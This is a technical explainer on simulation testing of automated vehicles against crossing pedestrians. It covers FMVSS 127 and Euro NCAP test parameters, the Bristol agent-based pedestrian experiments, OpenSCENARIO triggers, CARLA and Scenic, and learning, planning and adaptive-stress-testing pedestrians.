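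The American equivalent is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, or FMVSS 127. It covers automatic emergency braking in ordinary new cars and light trucks, not specifically in self-driving ones. Its text, in the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets out the following crossing tests, shown here with Euro NCAP's:

| Test | Car's speed | Pedestrian's speed | Point of impact if the car does nothing |
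|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, adult from the near side | 10 to 60 km/h | 5 km/h | 10% to 90% |
| Euro NCAP, adult running from the far side | 10 to 60 km/h | 8 km/h | 10% to 90% |
| Euro NCAP, child from behind parked cars | 10 to 60 km/h | 5 km/h | 25% to 75% |
| FMVSS 127, adult from the right | 10 to 60 km/h | 5 km/h | 25% or 50% |
| FMVSS 127, adult from the left | 10 to 60 km/h | 8 km/h | 50% |
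| FMVSS 127, child from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | 5 km/h | 50% |

The Bristol car's 9 metres per second is about 32 km/h, in the middle of these ranges, and its pedestrians walk at 5 km/h.

In CPNA-25, a car 1.8 metres wide hits the dummy 45 centimetres in from the car's side. The dummy moves at 5 km/h and covers that distance in about a third of a second, so if the car is travelling at 30 km/h, it is less than 3 metres away when the dummy enters its path. If the zone were as wide as the car, the Bristol rule would discard CPNA-25 as unavoidable at every speed in the protocol.

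Cars can pass the test because they have time to see the pedestrian coming. In the American version, the car must hold a steady speed from 4.0 seconds before the expected impact. The dummy starts 4 metres to the right of the car's centre line and takes a little under three seconds to reach the point of impact. At 60 km/h, the car is 40 to 50 metres away when the dummy sets off, and by the Highway Code's figures a driver could stop in 32 metres. So the same crossing may be avoidable if timed from when the pedestrian sets off, but unavoidable if timed from when they are in front of the car. A Bristol-style zone needs to be wide enough to include the first part of the walk, or it will exclude crossings that ordinary production cars have to handle.

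The two programmes also treat collisions differently: under FMVSS 127, the car fails if it touches the dummy at all, while Euro NCAP grades each result by colour. Manufacturers predict, and may use simulation to do so, how their car will perform at each combination of speed and impact point. The laboratory then tests a random selection of these combinations on a track, three for the standard daytime version of CPNA, and allows a tolerance of 2 km/h on the impact speed. It may also run a harder variant in which the CPNA-25 pedestrian walks at 8 km/h, according to Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026).

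FMVSS 127 also includes two tests for needless braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used in roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of braking in each test.

*FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test equipment supplier 4activeSystems, describes the American standard as tougher than both Euro NCAP and the UN's emergency braking rule, Regulation 152, with higher speeds and a ban on contact. For crossing pedestrians, the claim about speeds doesn't hold against Euro NCAP, which also tests at up to 60 km/h and tests the hidden child 10 km/h faster than the American standard does.

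### Pedestrians behind parked cars

When parked cars hide the pedestrian, timing can't start until the pedestrian comes into the test car's view. The American child test gives enough detail to calculate roughly when that happens. The child starts 4 metres to the right of the test car's centre line, behind two parked cars whose near sides are at least 2.2 metres from that line. The front of the nearest parked car is a metre short of the child's path.

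At the minimum of 2.2 metres, with the car at the top speed of 50 km/h and a sensor at the centre of its front, the line of sight clears the corner of the parked car when the child is about 2.3 metres from the centre line. The moving car is then 23 metres away, 1.66 seconds before impact. By the formula of Harper and colleagues, a Highway Code driver needs 23.5 metres to stop at this speed, while a machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs 17 metres.

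So at the top of its range, the American standard requires a car to avoid a collision that would fall just inside the unavoidable part of the road under the Bristol definition. The margin is only half a metre, and the parked cars may be further to the right, which would give the car more time. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) also corrected an error in the original version of this scenario, six months after the standard came out.

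The Bristol street has no parked cars, and the pedestrians are in full view from the start. A collision with a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead counts as unavoidable, but a careful driver might have slowed down on seeing them at the kerb. At 10 mph, the stopping distance is about 4.5 metres.

### The delay to the American standard

FMVSS 127 dates from May 2024, and most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). An industry association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

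On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The proposal is still open for comment and the 2029 date stands for now, although the headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound settled. The agency says the technology has advanced less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and found it odd while the same department is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars.

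The test results show that many cars on sale can fail to avoid a crossing pedestrian even when the collision is avoidable in theory, with seconds to spare.

### Replaying the crossing with a reference driver

A tester can replay the same crossing with a simulated human driver at the wheel rather than calculate a distance. If that driver avoids the pedestrian, the collision was avoidable and the self-driving car should have avoided it too. The replay can account for parked cars, a wet road and room to swerve, as long as the simulated driver responds to them realistically.

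Waymo has used such a model for years under the name NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with "eyes on the conflict". NIEON focuses on when an attentive person would react. In 2026 the company introduced a successor, ReD ("Reference Driver"), developed with Delft University of Technology. According to Waymo (2026), ReD also models whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both, and can slow down early to avoid danger. Slowing early matters for the pedestrian at the kerb, because a reference driver who would have slowed down can show that an "unavoidable" collision was avoidable a few seconds earlier.

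*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. At each time step, the simulated driver estimates another vehicle's distance from its apparent size and how fast that size is growing. The driver does not detect growth below a certain rate. It then simulates many ways the other vehicle might move, assuming the vehicle will obey the rules of the road until it visibly breaks them.

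The driver also keeps a running total of "surprise", a measure of how badly the current plan is turning out. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver drops the plan and looks for a better one, weighing the risk and speed of a collision against staying in the lane and not braking or steering too harshly. Moving the foot between the pedals then takes another 0.2 seconds. Reaction time is therefore longer when the danger is hard to recognise and shorter when it is obvious, whereas the Highway Code's figures use a fixed 0.67 seconds.

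Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human behaviour in three conflicts: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car cutting across the lane, and a car pulling out at a junction. They adjusted the settings by hand to fit the first two and left them unchanged for the third. All three involve another car, so the results don't show how well the model would represent a driver who sees someone step off a kerb. The researchers also wrote separate norms of road behaviour for each conflict, and someone would have to do the same for pedestrians.

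A pedestrian is also narrower than a car, at perhaps half a metre wide compared with 1.8 metres. At a given distance and closing speed, how fast an object grows in the driver's view is proportional to its width, so by this cue alone the driver would notice a pedestrian only at about half the distance at which they would notice a car. Real drivers also notice movement from the side, which may well matter more when someone is crossing.

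Waymo uses ReD to judge its own cars, so it has a stake in where the benchmark is set. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test the model on their own crossings. They would need to run each crossing more than once because the simulated driver's predictions and plans come from random samples, and the same driver may avoid a pedestrian in some runs and hit them in others. The tester has to decide how many runs must end without a collision for the crossing to count as avoidable.

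## Pedestrians that follow simple rules for stepping out

After defining the precondition zone, testers need pedestrians who enter it. In the Bristol experiment, Chance and colleagues compared four ways of programming them. With three pedestrians, the most effective way was a single rule that made a pedestrian cross when the car came within a fixed distance.

### The street and its grid

The 99-metre street has two lanes with a 3-metre pavement on either side. The simulator divides it into 792 cells, each 1.5 metres square, with 12 across and 66 along. The car takes up three cells by two and moves six cells along the left-hand lane every one-second tick. A pedestrian moves one cell per tick, or 1.5 metres per second, which is slightly faster than the stated 1.4. There is no other traffic.

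Each run starts with between 1 and 20 pedestrians on random cells of the pavement. The program leaves out cells from which nobody could get in front of the car in time. A run ends when a pedestrian enters the zone or when the car reaches the end of the road, after 11 ticks.

The team ran each behaviour 1,000 times and used the same list of starting positions for all four, so that differences in starting position couldn't favour any of them. The Trustworthy Systems Lab, the Bristol group that published the experiment's code, lists 12 group sizes, which would make 48,000 runs in total if each behaviour had 1,000 runs at each size. With 1,000 runs, the margin of error on an activation rate is about three percentage points at most. *Automated Approaches to Test Generation in Simulation-based Verification*, a set of conference slides (Chance, 2022), gives the number of repeats as 10,000. Its activation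 rates match the paper's to the decimal place, so either the 1,000 or the 10,000 is probably a mistake.

### Four rules for crossing

In every tick, each pedestrian follows one of these rules:

```
RANDOM
    pick one: stand still, forward, backward, left, right

CONSTRAINED RANDOM
    if already crossing:             keep crossing
    else if a random draw comes up:  start crossing
    else:                            walk along the pavement

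PROXIMITY
    if already crossing:             keep crossing
    else if car within 15 cells:     start crossing
    else:                            walk along the pavement

ELECTION
    if already crossing:             keep crossing
    else if car within 15 cells
         and nobody elected yet
         and nearest to the car:     start crossing
    else:                            walk along the pavement
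```

The random pedestrian can wander anywhere, including up and down the middle of the road. The constrained random pedestrian differs from the proximity pedestrian only in how it chooses when to step out. Chance and colleagues included it so that comparing the two would show how much it helps to know where the car is.

The 15 cells (22.5 metres) are a "city-block" distance, which adds the cells along the road to the cells across it. Under the proximity rule, everyone within range crosses, so several people may step out at once. Under the election rule, only one person crosses, which looks more like an ordinary street but allows only one attempt per run.

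### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The paper describes these pedestrians as belief-desire-intention agents, a programming approach it traces to work by Georgeff and Lansky in the 1980s. The three words are labels for stored data. A pedestrian's beliefs are what the program has recorded about the street, such as the car's position and whether anyone else is crossing. Its desires are the goals the programmer has given it, in this case to be in the precondition zone. Its intentions are the plans it has started but not yet finished.

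The program goes through the same cycle in every tick. It reads the positions on the street and updates the beliefs. It then looks through a library of plans for one whose conditions match those beliefs, adopts that plan as an intention, and carries out one step of it. In AgentSpeak, the language that the agent interpreter Jason runs, a plan for the proximity pedestrian might look like this:

```
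+car_near : on_pavement <- !cross_road.
```

The part before the colon is the event that triggers the plan, the middle part is the condition that must hold at that moment, and the part after the arrow is what the pedestrian then does. Because crossing is now an intention, the pedestrian keeps crossing in later ticks without rechecking the distance. An engineer could add a second plan, for example to step back if the car doesn't slow down, without rewriting the first.

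That flexibility hardly matters for the four behaviours in the experiment. The proximity pedestrian has one goal and one plan, and a plain if-statement would produce the same tests. The published code suggests this too. Chance and colleagues say each behaviour ran in Jason, but the Trustworthy Systems Lab describes a Python script in which the user picks a behaviour by number, from 0 to 3. The approach makes more sense for pedestrians with several goals that can conflict, or for a group whose members must coordinate. The election behaviour needs some coordination, and its code is by far the longest.

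### Results with three pedestrians

Chance and colleagues give their most detailed figures for runs with three pedestrians. The ticks and the processor time are averages over the successful runs, and the processor time covers only the pedestrians.

| Behaviour | Activation rate | Ticks to reach the zone | Processor time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.7% | 9.11 | 0.09 s | 23 |
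| Constrained random | 56.0% | 8.83 | 0.08 s | 82 |
| Proximity | 85.5% | 6.79 | 0.37 s | 86 |
| Election | 71.7% | 6.59 | 0.49 s | 235 |

Moving from constrained random to proximity gives the most improvement for the code added, raising the activation rate by almost 30 percentage points with four more lines. The election rule takes another 149 lines and lowers the rate by 14 points, because a run fails if the elected pedestrian misses the zone.

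The processor times look bad for the pedestrians who react to the car, since they need four to five times as much as the random ones. The paper answers that they reach the zone in fewer ticks. The comparison of 6.79 ticks with 9.11 actually undersells them, because it leaves out the failed runs. A failed run lasts the full 11 ticks, and with random pedestrians there are 57 failures for every 43 successes. Counting those, the simulator has to run for this long to get one usable test:

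random: 9.11 + (57.3 ÷ 42.7) × 11 ≈ 23.9 ticks

proximity: 6.79 + (14.5 ÷ 85.5) × 11 ≈ 8.7 ticks

The election comes out at 10.9 ticks, so it is slower than proximity overall even though its successful runs are slightly shorter.

Failed runs take up processor time too. If they take about as long as successful ones, a usable test needs 0.21 seconds of pedestrian computation with random pedestrians and 0.43 seconds with proximity. The proximity rule adds 0.22 seconds of computation but saves 15 ticks, so it saves time overall if the rest of the simulation takes more than about 15 milliseconds per tick. The Bristol grid may well run faster than that. But a three-dimensional simulator that has to draw 20 camera frames for each second of driving almost certainly takes longer, so in realistic use the proximity rule produces usable tests in less time.

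### Why the lead shrinks in a crowd

With a single pedestrian, the reactive behaviours activated the rule more than twice as often as the random behaviour did, but the difference mostly disappeared with ten or more. Chance and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the street is so full that somebody is bound to be in the zone.

If each pedestrian has the same chance p of reaching the zone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n pedestrians reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The three-pedestrian results then imply a p of 17% for a random pedestrian and 47% for a proximity pedestrian. The other rows of this table are estimates calculated from those two values.

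| Pedestrians | Random | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 47% |
| 3 (measured) | 42.7% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 60% | 96% |
| 10 | 84% | over 99% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99% |

Beyond about five pedestrians, the proximity rule has little room left to improve, and the random rule catches up. On these numbers, one proximity pedestrian is as effective as between three and four random ones. This fits Chance's slides, which equate one reactive agent with four random ones.

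Ten random pedestrians do about as well as three who follow the rules and watch the car, but only if the car ignores them. A real driving system would see people wandering about in the road from the start and slow down or stop long before any of them was in the zone.

The election rule doesn't follow the formula because adding pedestrians doesn't increase the number of attempts. With two or more pedestrians, the election rule's activation rate was about 10% lower than the proximity rule's.

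### Two figures that don't add up

With only one pedestrian on the street, that pedestrian is always the nearest, so the election and proximity rules should give identical results. Chance and colleagues nevertheless report a rate 2.2% higher for election. If the runs shared their starting positions but not every later random choice, such as which way the pedestrian walks along the pavement, a gap of that size would not be surprising for 1,000 runs. In Franco-Vivo's follow-up study, the results for the two rules were exactly equal with one pedestrian, so the election rule's small lead is best ignored.

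The scores for how natural the pedestrians look are also odd. The team deducted one point per tick and five more for each tick spent in the road, and added 100 for entering the zone. A "combined score" multiplies the result by the activation rate. For three pedestrians, the paper reports combined scores of 0.254 for random, 0.287 for constrained random, 0.540 for proximity and 1.470 for election.

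The last number is almost certainly wrong. Chance and colleagues plot the combined scores on a scale that ends at 1, and they write that the proximity rule did better than the election rule in groups of this size. They also found no significant difference between the two rules' natural-behaviour scores. Since the election rule activated the assertion less often, its combined score should be a little lower than 0.540, roughly 0.45.

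Chance's slides list different scores (0.56, 0.52, 0.78 and 0.83) next to the same activation rates. They label these scores as realism but don't explain how they relate to the paper's. Both sets rank the reactive pedestrians above the random ones, as expected, since the random ones lose five points for every second they stay in the road. Neither set can show that electing one pedestrian justifies 149 lines of code.

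### When the pedestrian has to leave the kerb

The zone is 12 to 21 metres ahead of the car, but the pedestrian needs time to walk there, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. To be in the zone on arrival, the pedestrian has to set off earlier:

step-off distance = zone distance + car speed × (sideways distance ÷ walking speed)

The Bristol paper doesn't state the car's position in its 6-metre lane. If the car drives in the middle, its path begins 1.5 metres from the near kerb. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers that distance in 1.07 seconds, during which the car travels 9.6 metres. The pedestrian therefore has to leave the near kerb when the car is about 22 to 31 metres away (12 + 9.6 to 21 + 9.6).

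A pedestrian starting from the far kerb has to cross the other lane first and walks 7.5 metres before reaching the car's path. That takes 5.4 seconds, during which the car travels 48 metres. The right moment to step out is when the car is about 60 to 69 metres away.

The two ranges are far apart, so no single trigger distance works for both pavements. A pedestrian on the near side who stepped out when the car was 65 metres away would cross the whole lane before the car had covered 40 metres. One on the far side who waited until the car was 25 metres away would still be in the other lane when it passed.

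Even for pedestrians on the same pavement, a single distance barely works. Someone who starts 1.5 metres further back needs another 1.07 seconds, which moves the range to 31 to 40 metres. The zone lasts only one second, so a delay of just over a second misses it altogether. Walking speed also changes the range. At 8 km/h, the speed in the harder variant of Euro NCAP's crossing test, the range for the near kerb is 18 to 27 metres.

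### What a 15-cell radius can catch

Under the Bristol rule, a pedestrian steps out when the car is within a city-block distance of 22.5 metres. For a pedestrian at the near kerb, 1.5 metres of that is sideways, so the car is at most 21 metres away along the road. By the calculation above, that is about half a metre too late. For a pedestrian at the far kerb, the car is at most 15 metres away along the road and will pass in 1.7 seconds. By then the pedestrian has walked little more than 2 metres.

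If these assumptions were all correct, the proximity rule would hardly ever work, yet it activated the assertion in 85.5% of runs. Most likely, the zone in the experiment covers the full width of the lane, so a pedestrian is in it immediately after stepping off the near kerb. The rule's radius of 15 cells fits this explanation, because the far edge of the zone is 14 cells ahead of the car and the sideways distance adds one more. The car moves six cells per tick, so it is between 12 and 21 metres from the pedestrian when the rule fires, which is exactly the range the zone covers. A pedestrian who steps off at that moment lands in the zone, provided the simulator moves the pedestrian before it moves the car.

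A wider zone doesn't help pedestrians on the far pavement. They would still have to walk 6 metres to reach the car's lane and would have to set off when the car was 51 to 60 metres away. It is quite possible that none of them activated the rule. If half the pedestrians start on that side and fail, and all the others succeed, at least one of three pedestrians would activate the rule in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of runs. That is close to the measured 85.5%, but the match may be a coincidence, because a pedestrian at the back of the near pavement should sometimes fail too.

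The car's speed creates a bigger problem than the pavement does. This table gives the right moment for a pedestrian at the near kerb to step out, for three car speeds. It uses the Highway Code zone for each speed and the narrower reading of the zone, in which it is only as wide as the car.

| Speed of the car | Distance of the car at step-off | Time until the car arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 22 to 31 m | 2.4 to 3.4 s |
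| 30 mph | 37 to 50 m | 2.7 to 3.7 s |
| 40 mph | 55 to 73 m | 3.1 to 4.1 s |

No single distance works at more than one of the three speeds in the table, but a pedestrian who steps out when the car is 3.2 seconds away reaches the zone at all of them. A driving system that chooses its own speed is therefore easier to test with a rule based on time. Better still, each pedestrian could use the formula to calculate when to step out, which would also account for pedestrians who start from the far pavement or walk faster than average.

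The experiment compares the proximity rule with random behaviour, which is a weak baseline. A pedestrian that calculates when to step out would have been a strong baseline, and the timing is easy to work out for a car at constant speed, but the experiment does not include one.

### A car that never braked

The largest limit of the experiment is that Chance and colleagues couldn't record whether the car passed or failed, because each run stopped as soon as a pedestrian entered the zone. One of their criteria for a good test is that it detects failures, and they use the activation rate as a stand-in for this. The study therefore doesn't show whether the proximity rule finds more faults per hour than random pedestrians do.

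They also call the reactive pedestrians robust to change, because every run had different starting positions. But the road, the car's speed and the rule under test stayed the same, and the table above suggests that changing the speed alone would stop the 15-cell trigger from working. The team's later simulator, CAV-Gym, has no grid, and its braking zones adapt during the run, according to Chance.

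The checker can also misclassify a test because the car reacts to the pedestrian. Suppose a pedestrian leaves the near kerb when the car is 25 metres away, and the car detects the pedestrian within 0.2 seconds and brakes hard, at 6.75 metres per second squared. When the pedestrian reaches the car's path, the car is still 18 metres away and has slowed to about 3 metres per second. If the testbench recalculates the zone from the current speed, the zone now stretches from 3 to 6 metres ahead of the car. The car responds very well and stops less than a metre later, but the checker records a vacuous pass because the pedestrian is far beyond the zone.

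A system that continued at full speed for another second would have activated the rule. So a low activation rate could mean badly timed pedestrians or a very good car. One solution is to fix the zone when the pedestrian leaves the kerb, using the car's speed at that moment. In this example, the zone would then run from 12 to 21 metres, and the encounter would count.

### Writing the triggers in OpenSCENARIO

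Testers no longer need to write their own simulator to use such rules, because many simulators can read OpenSCENARIO XML, a standard file format for describing what road users do in a simulated test. In *7.6 Conditions and triggers*, ASAM, the industry association that maintains the format, defines a trigger as one or more groups of conditions. The trigger is true when every condition in at least one group is true.

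The proximity rule needs only one condition. Here is the core of it, with a distance of 25 metres for a pedestrian at the near kerb and a car at 20 mph:

```xml
<Condition name="carIsNear" delay="0" conditionEdge="none">
  <ByEntityCondition>
    <TriggeringEntities triggeringEntitiesRule="any">
      <EntityRef entityRef="car"/>
    </TriggeringEntities>
    <EntityCondition>
      <RelativeDistanceCondition entityRef="pedestrian1"
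        relativeDistanceType="longitudinal"
        freespace="true" rule="lessThan" value="25"/>
    </EntityCondition>
  </ByEntityCondition>
</Condition>
```

Setting `conditionEdge` to "rising" can spoil a test without any error message. The condition is then true only at a step where the car is in range and was out of range one step earlier. ASAM specifies that a condition which is true from the beginning doesn't count as rising, so a pedestrian who starts within 25 metres of the car would never step out.

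The other setting is `freespace`. According to ASAM's *Class RelativeDistanceCondition*, "true" measures the distance between the closest points of the boxes around the car and the pedestrian, and "false" measures the distance between their reference points. If the reference point is in the middle of a 4.5-metre car, the difference is 2.25 metres. A car moving at 9 metres per second covers that in a quarter of a second, which is a quarter of the Bristol zone.

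The constrained random pedestrian needs a condition on the simulation clock, with a different random time for each run. Election is harder because a condition that covers several road users can only require that all of them meet it or that at least one does, so it can't pick out the nearest. A workable substitute is a trigger for each pedestrian that requires the car to be within range and nobody else to have started crossing. The first pedestrian to come within range then crosses, and this is usually the nearest one. The fully random pedestrian has no natural equivalent and needs a custom program to control it.

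To trigger the pedestrian by time, the tester can replace the distance condition with one on time headway, which is the car's distance divided by its speed. Commercial testing software also offers ready-made time triggers. In Foretellix's scenario template *Crossing VRU family base*, for example, a group of pedestrians or other vulnerable road users starts moving when the time gap to the car falls to a value the tester sets.

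OpenSCENARIO 2.0 is a separate language that reads more like a computer program. ASAM's *6 Triggers* explains how to convert the old triggers' conditions into a single true-or-false expression, which the scenario's writer can place after a "wait" statement.

### Adjusting the pedestrian's speed

A trigger controls only when the pedestrian sets off. If the car changes speed afterwards, the two may miss each other. OpenSCENARIO's SynchronizeAction addresses this by adjusting a road user's speed so that it reaches a chosen point at the same moment as the car reaches another. According to ASAM's *7.4 Actions*, its purpose is to create repeatable situations even when the vehicle behaves unpredictably, for example when a person is driving.

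ASAM's *11.9 Synchronized arrival to intersection* combines synchronized arrival with a distance trigger. The vehicle under test approaches a junction at 10 metres per second while another vehicle waits on the side road. When the two are less than 70 metres apart, the second vehicle starts to move and adjusts its speed so that it reaches its target point on time, travelling at 7 metres per second.

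For a Bristol-style crossing, the tester could put the pedestrian's point at the edge of the car's path and the car's point 16 metres before it. The pedestrian would then enter the car's path when the car was 16 metres away, in the middle of the zone, even if the car had slowed a little.

The synchronisation should end before the place of impact. If the tester puts both points there, the pedestrian slows down when the car does, and the two stay on course to collide. People don't behave like that, and a car could fail such a test despite braking in good time. In ASAM's own example at a junction, the synchronisation stops before the two vehicles meet, so the vehicle under test has a chance to react.

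In an account published by ASAM, the software company Vector describes using the action to model Euro NCAP's official tests with cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Vector has released the resulting files for anyone to use.

### Crossings in CARLA

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator, and its companion program, ScenarioRunner, plays OpenSCENARIO files in it. CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support* lists conditions on distance, time headway and time to collision as supported, so both the Bristol trigger and its time-based version should work. The same page lists SynchronizeAction as unsupported, but CARLA's changelog lists support for it as added in version 0.9.11, so it would be safest to test it before relying on it.

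OpenSCENARIO 1.0 has no way to define a pass or a fail, so CARLA uses the conditions that end a scenario, including one for collisions. This collision check will pass a run in which the pedestrian never left the pavement. The scenario file can test whether the pedestrian has started crossing, but they may still have started too early or too late for the zone, so the tester also has to log the car's distance.

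Testers who don't want to write a scenario file can start from CARLA's built-in scenarios. In PedestrianCrossing, a group of people walks over a crossing in plain view. In DynamicObjectCrossing, a person steps out from a hidden position, and in ParkingCrossingPedestrian, a person steps out from behind a parked vehicle.

Scenic, a programming language for simulated scenarios, includes a crossing behaviour for CARLA. The pedestrian waits until the car is within a threshold distance, then keeps adjusting speed so that both reach the crossing point at the same time. The default threshold is 10 metres, which is shorter than the 12-metre stopping distance of a car at 20 mph. At that speed, every collision staged with the default threshold is unavoidable by the Bristol definition.

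The Scenic code sets a minimum walking speed of 1 metre per second, which keeps the pedestrian moving if the car stops, but it sets no maximum. On the Bristol street, the far kerb is 9 metres from the middle of the car's path. With the default threshold, a pedestrian starting there would have to cross at about 42 mph to meet the car.

The University of Waterloo's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, an open-source set of the 2026 tests, takes a different approach to the same problem. Its developers noticed that cars could pass the tests without having to avoid a collision. They therefore made pedestrians with a fixed walking speed start at the moment calculated to produce a collision, and let other pedestrians adjust their speed on the way.

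They also found that the choice of target point matters when the car is turning. If the program keeps predicting the collision point from the car's current heading, a sharp right turn moves that point away from the pedestrian, who has to speed up abruptly to reach it. If the target is a fixed point on the car's route, the pedestrian can approach at a steady pace.

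## Pedestrians that learn or plan when to step out

The proximity rule requires an engineer to choose the distance at which a pedestrian starts to cross. A program can instead find the right moment itself, either through practice or by predicting where the car will be. Franco-Vivo added one pedestrian of each kind to the four simple behaviours from the earlier Bristol study. The tests use the same street but the newer CAV-Gym simulator, and each test still ends as soon as a pedestrian enters the precondition zone.

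### Learning by trial and error

The learning pedestrian uses Q-learning, which stores a number Q(s, a) for each combination of a situation s and an action a. The number estimates the total reward that will follow if the pedestrian takes that action now and the best-rated actions afterwards. Training repeats four steps:

1. Read the situation, for example "at the kerb, car 25 metres away".
2. Pick the action with the highest Q, or occasionally a random one, so that other actions get a trial too.
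3. Carry out the action for one tick, then record the reward r and the new situation s′.
4. Correct the stored number: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of each correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number stored for any action in the new situation.

Franco-Vivo doesn't state the reward, but the earlier study's score for natural behaviour would work. Suppose stepping out currently has a Q of 40, the best action in the next situation has a Q of 80, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. Under that score, the pedestrian loses 6 points for one tick in the road, so the new value is 40 + 0.1 × (−6 + 72 − 40) = 42.6. After thousands of corrections, stepping out has the highest value at the distances that usually lead to the zone.

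Nobody has to calculate those distances, but they suit only the car used in training, which here drives at a constant speed. A driving system that slows down for people at the kerb would probably need new training, and every practice run would have to include the real driving software.

### Planning a few seconds ahead

The other new pedestrian uses model predictive control, which needs no training. In each tick, the program predicts the car's movement over the next few seconds, compares possible walks and selects the one with the lowest cost. It carries out only the first step of that walk, then plans again from the new positions. The cost has three terms:

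cost = w₁ × (distance to the car, added up over time) + w₂ × (time in the road) + w₃ × (changes of direction)

The first term draws the pedestrian towards the car. The second discourages standing about in the road, and the third discourages zigzagging. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts.

None of the terms mentions the precondition zone, and this matters more than it might seem. Suppose a pedestrian is walking along the kerb towards a car that is 21 metres away. The middle of the car's path is 3 metres from the kerb, and the car will draw level with the pedestrian's present position in 2.33 seconds. Here are the costs of four simple plans for that period:

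| Plan | Distance term (metres × seconds) | Time in the road | Changes of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still at the kerb | 26.07 | 0 s | 0 |
| Keep walking towards the car on the pavement | 23.67 | 0 s | 0 |
| Turn and walk straight across | 24.74 | 2.33 s | 1 |
| Walk diagonally into the road, towards the car | 22.84 | 2.33 s | 1 |

Walking straight across, the crossing a tester wants, scores worse than staying on the pavement whatever the weights are. The planner chooses the diagonal walk only if 2.33w₂ + w₃ is less than 0.83w₁. With w₁ at 1, a weight of 0.4 on time in the road is enough to keep this pedestrian on the pavement. Franco-Vivo gives neither the weights nor the planning period, so the planner's results apply to one particular tuning. Replacing the distance to the car with the distance to the zone would be an easy improvement.

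### Activation rates and processor times

Franco-Vivo ran five sets of 100 tests for each behaviour and group size:

| Behaviour | Activation rate, one pedestrian | Activation rate, five pedestrians | Processor time, one | Processor time, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% | 0.7 ms | 8.2 ms |
| Constrained random | 5.6% | 29.8% | 0.7 ms | 7.9 ms |
| Proximity | 11.2% | 38.6% | 2.8 ms | 10.4 ms |
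| Election | 11.2% | 34.0% | 2.8 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Planner | 14.1% | 37.0% | 10.3 ms | 24.6 ms |
| Q-learning | 16.0% | 40.2% | 5.0 ms | 13.3 ms |

With 500 tests, the margin of error is about three percentage points for a single pedestrian and four for five. Q-learning's lead over the proximity rule is therefore probably real with one pedestrian, but not with five, and its lead over the planner could be chance. (The planner's 14.1% can't be exact, since it would mean 70.5 tests out of 500.)

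If a realistic simulator takes seconds per run, the number of runs matters much more than the processor times. One usable test takes about 26 runs with a random pedestrian, 9 with the proximity rule and 6 with Q-learning, excluding training. If training took 10,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,700 usable tests before Q-learning required fewer total runs than the proximity rule, which needs no training.

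All these rates are far below those of the earlier study. Its results with three pedestrians imply about 17% for a single random pedestrian and 47% for a single proximity pedestrian, compared with 3.8% and 11.2% here. In both studies, the proximity rule is nearly three times as effective as random movement. Both rates are lower here by a factor of a little over four, which suggests a cause common to all the behaviours, such as a narrower zone or shorter ticks. On the earlier grid, a single 1.5-metre step off the kerb was probably enough to enter the zone. CAV-Gym has no grid, so a pedestrian may have to walk further and arrive more precisely.

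### Why random pedestrians have the best coverage

Franco-Vivo also measured situation coverage, the share of possible starting arrangements and later conditions that the tests reach. Random pedestrians had the highest coverage. They wander all over the street, so they produce many different arrangements. Their tests also last longer and can add more situations to the count, because a test ends when the pedestrian enters the zone and random pedestrians rarely do.

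With one or two pedestrians, this measure almost penalises success. A fairer measure would count only the different ways of activating the assertion, distinguished by kerb, distance and walking speed. Franco-Vivo reports that with five pedestrians, when most behaviours succeed about equally often, the planner and Q-learning did reach more situations than the simpler rules.

The planner also had the best score for natural behaviour, but this is less impressive because its cost function already penalises time in the road and erratic turns, the kind of behaviour that lowers the score.

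### Searching for the likeliest collision

Adaptive stress testing continues to the collision, whereas the Bristol tests stop when the pedestrian arrives. The method began as a test for systems that keep aircraft apart. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) applied it to a car travelling at 25 mph towards a pedestrian crossing.

The method treats the test as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the current choice. The choices belong to the car's surroundings. At every time step, a search program picks six numbers for each pedestrian: acceleration along and across the road, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity in both directions. The simulator moves everyone accordingly and reports whether there was a collision. The reward is:

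- 0 for a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if the run ends without one
- −log(1 + M) for every step before that

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a choice is. For a single number, it is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. The pedestrian is expected to keep walking at a steady pace and the sensor to make no errors, so a collision that happens without a swerve or a faulty reading carries no penalty. The most likely collision should therefore earn the highest total reward.

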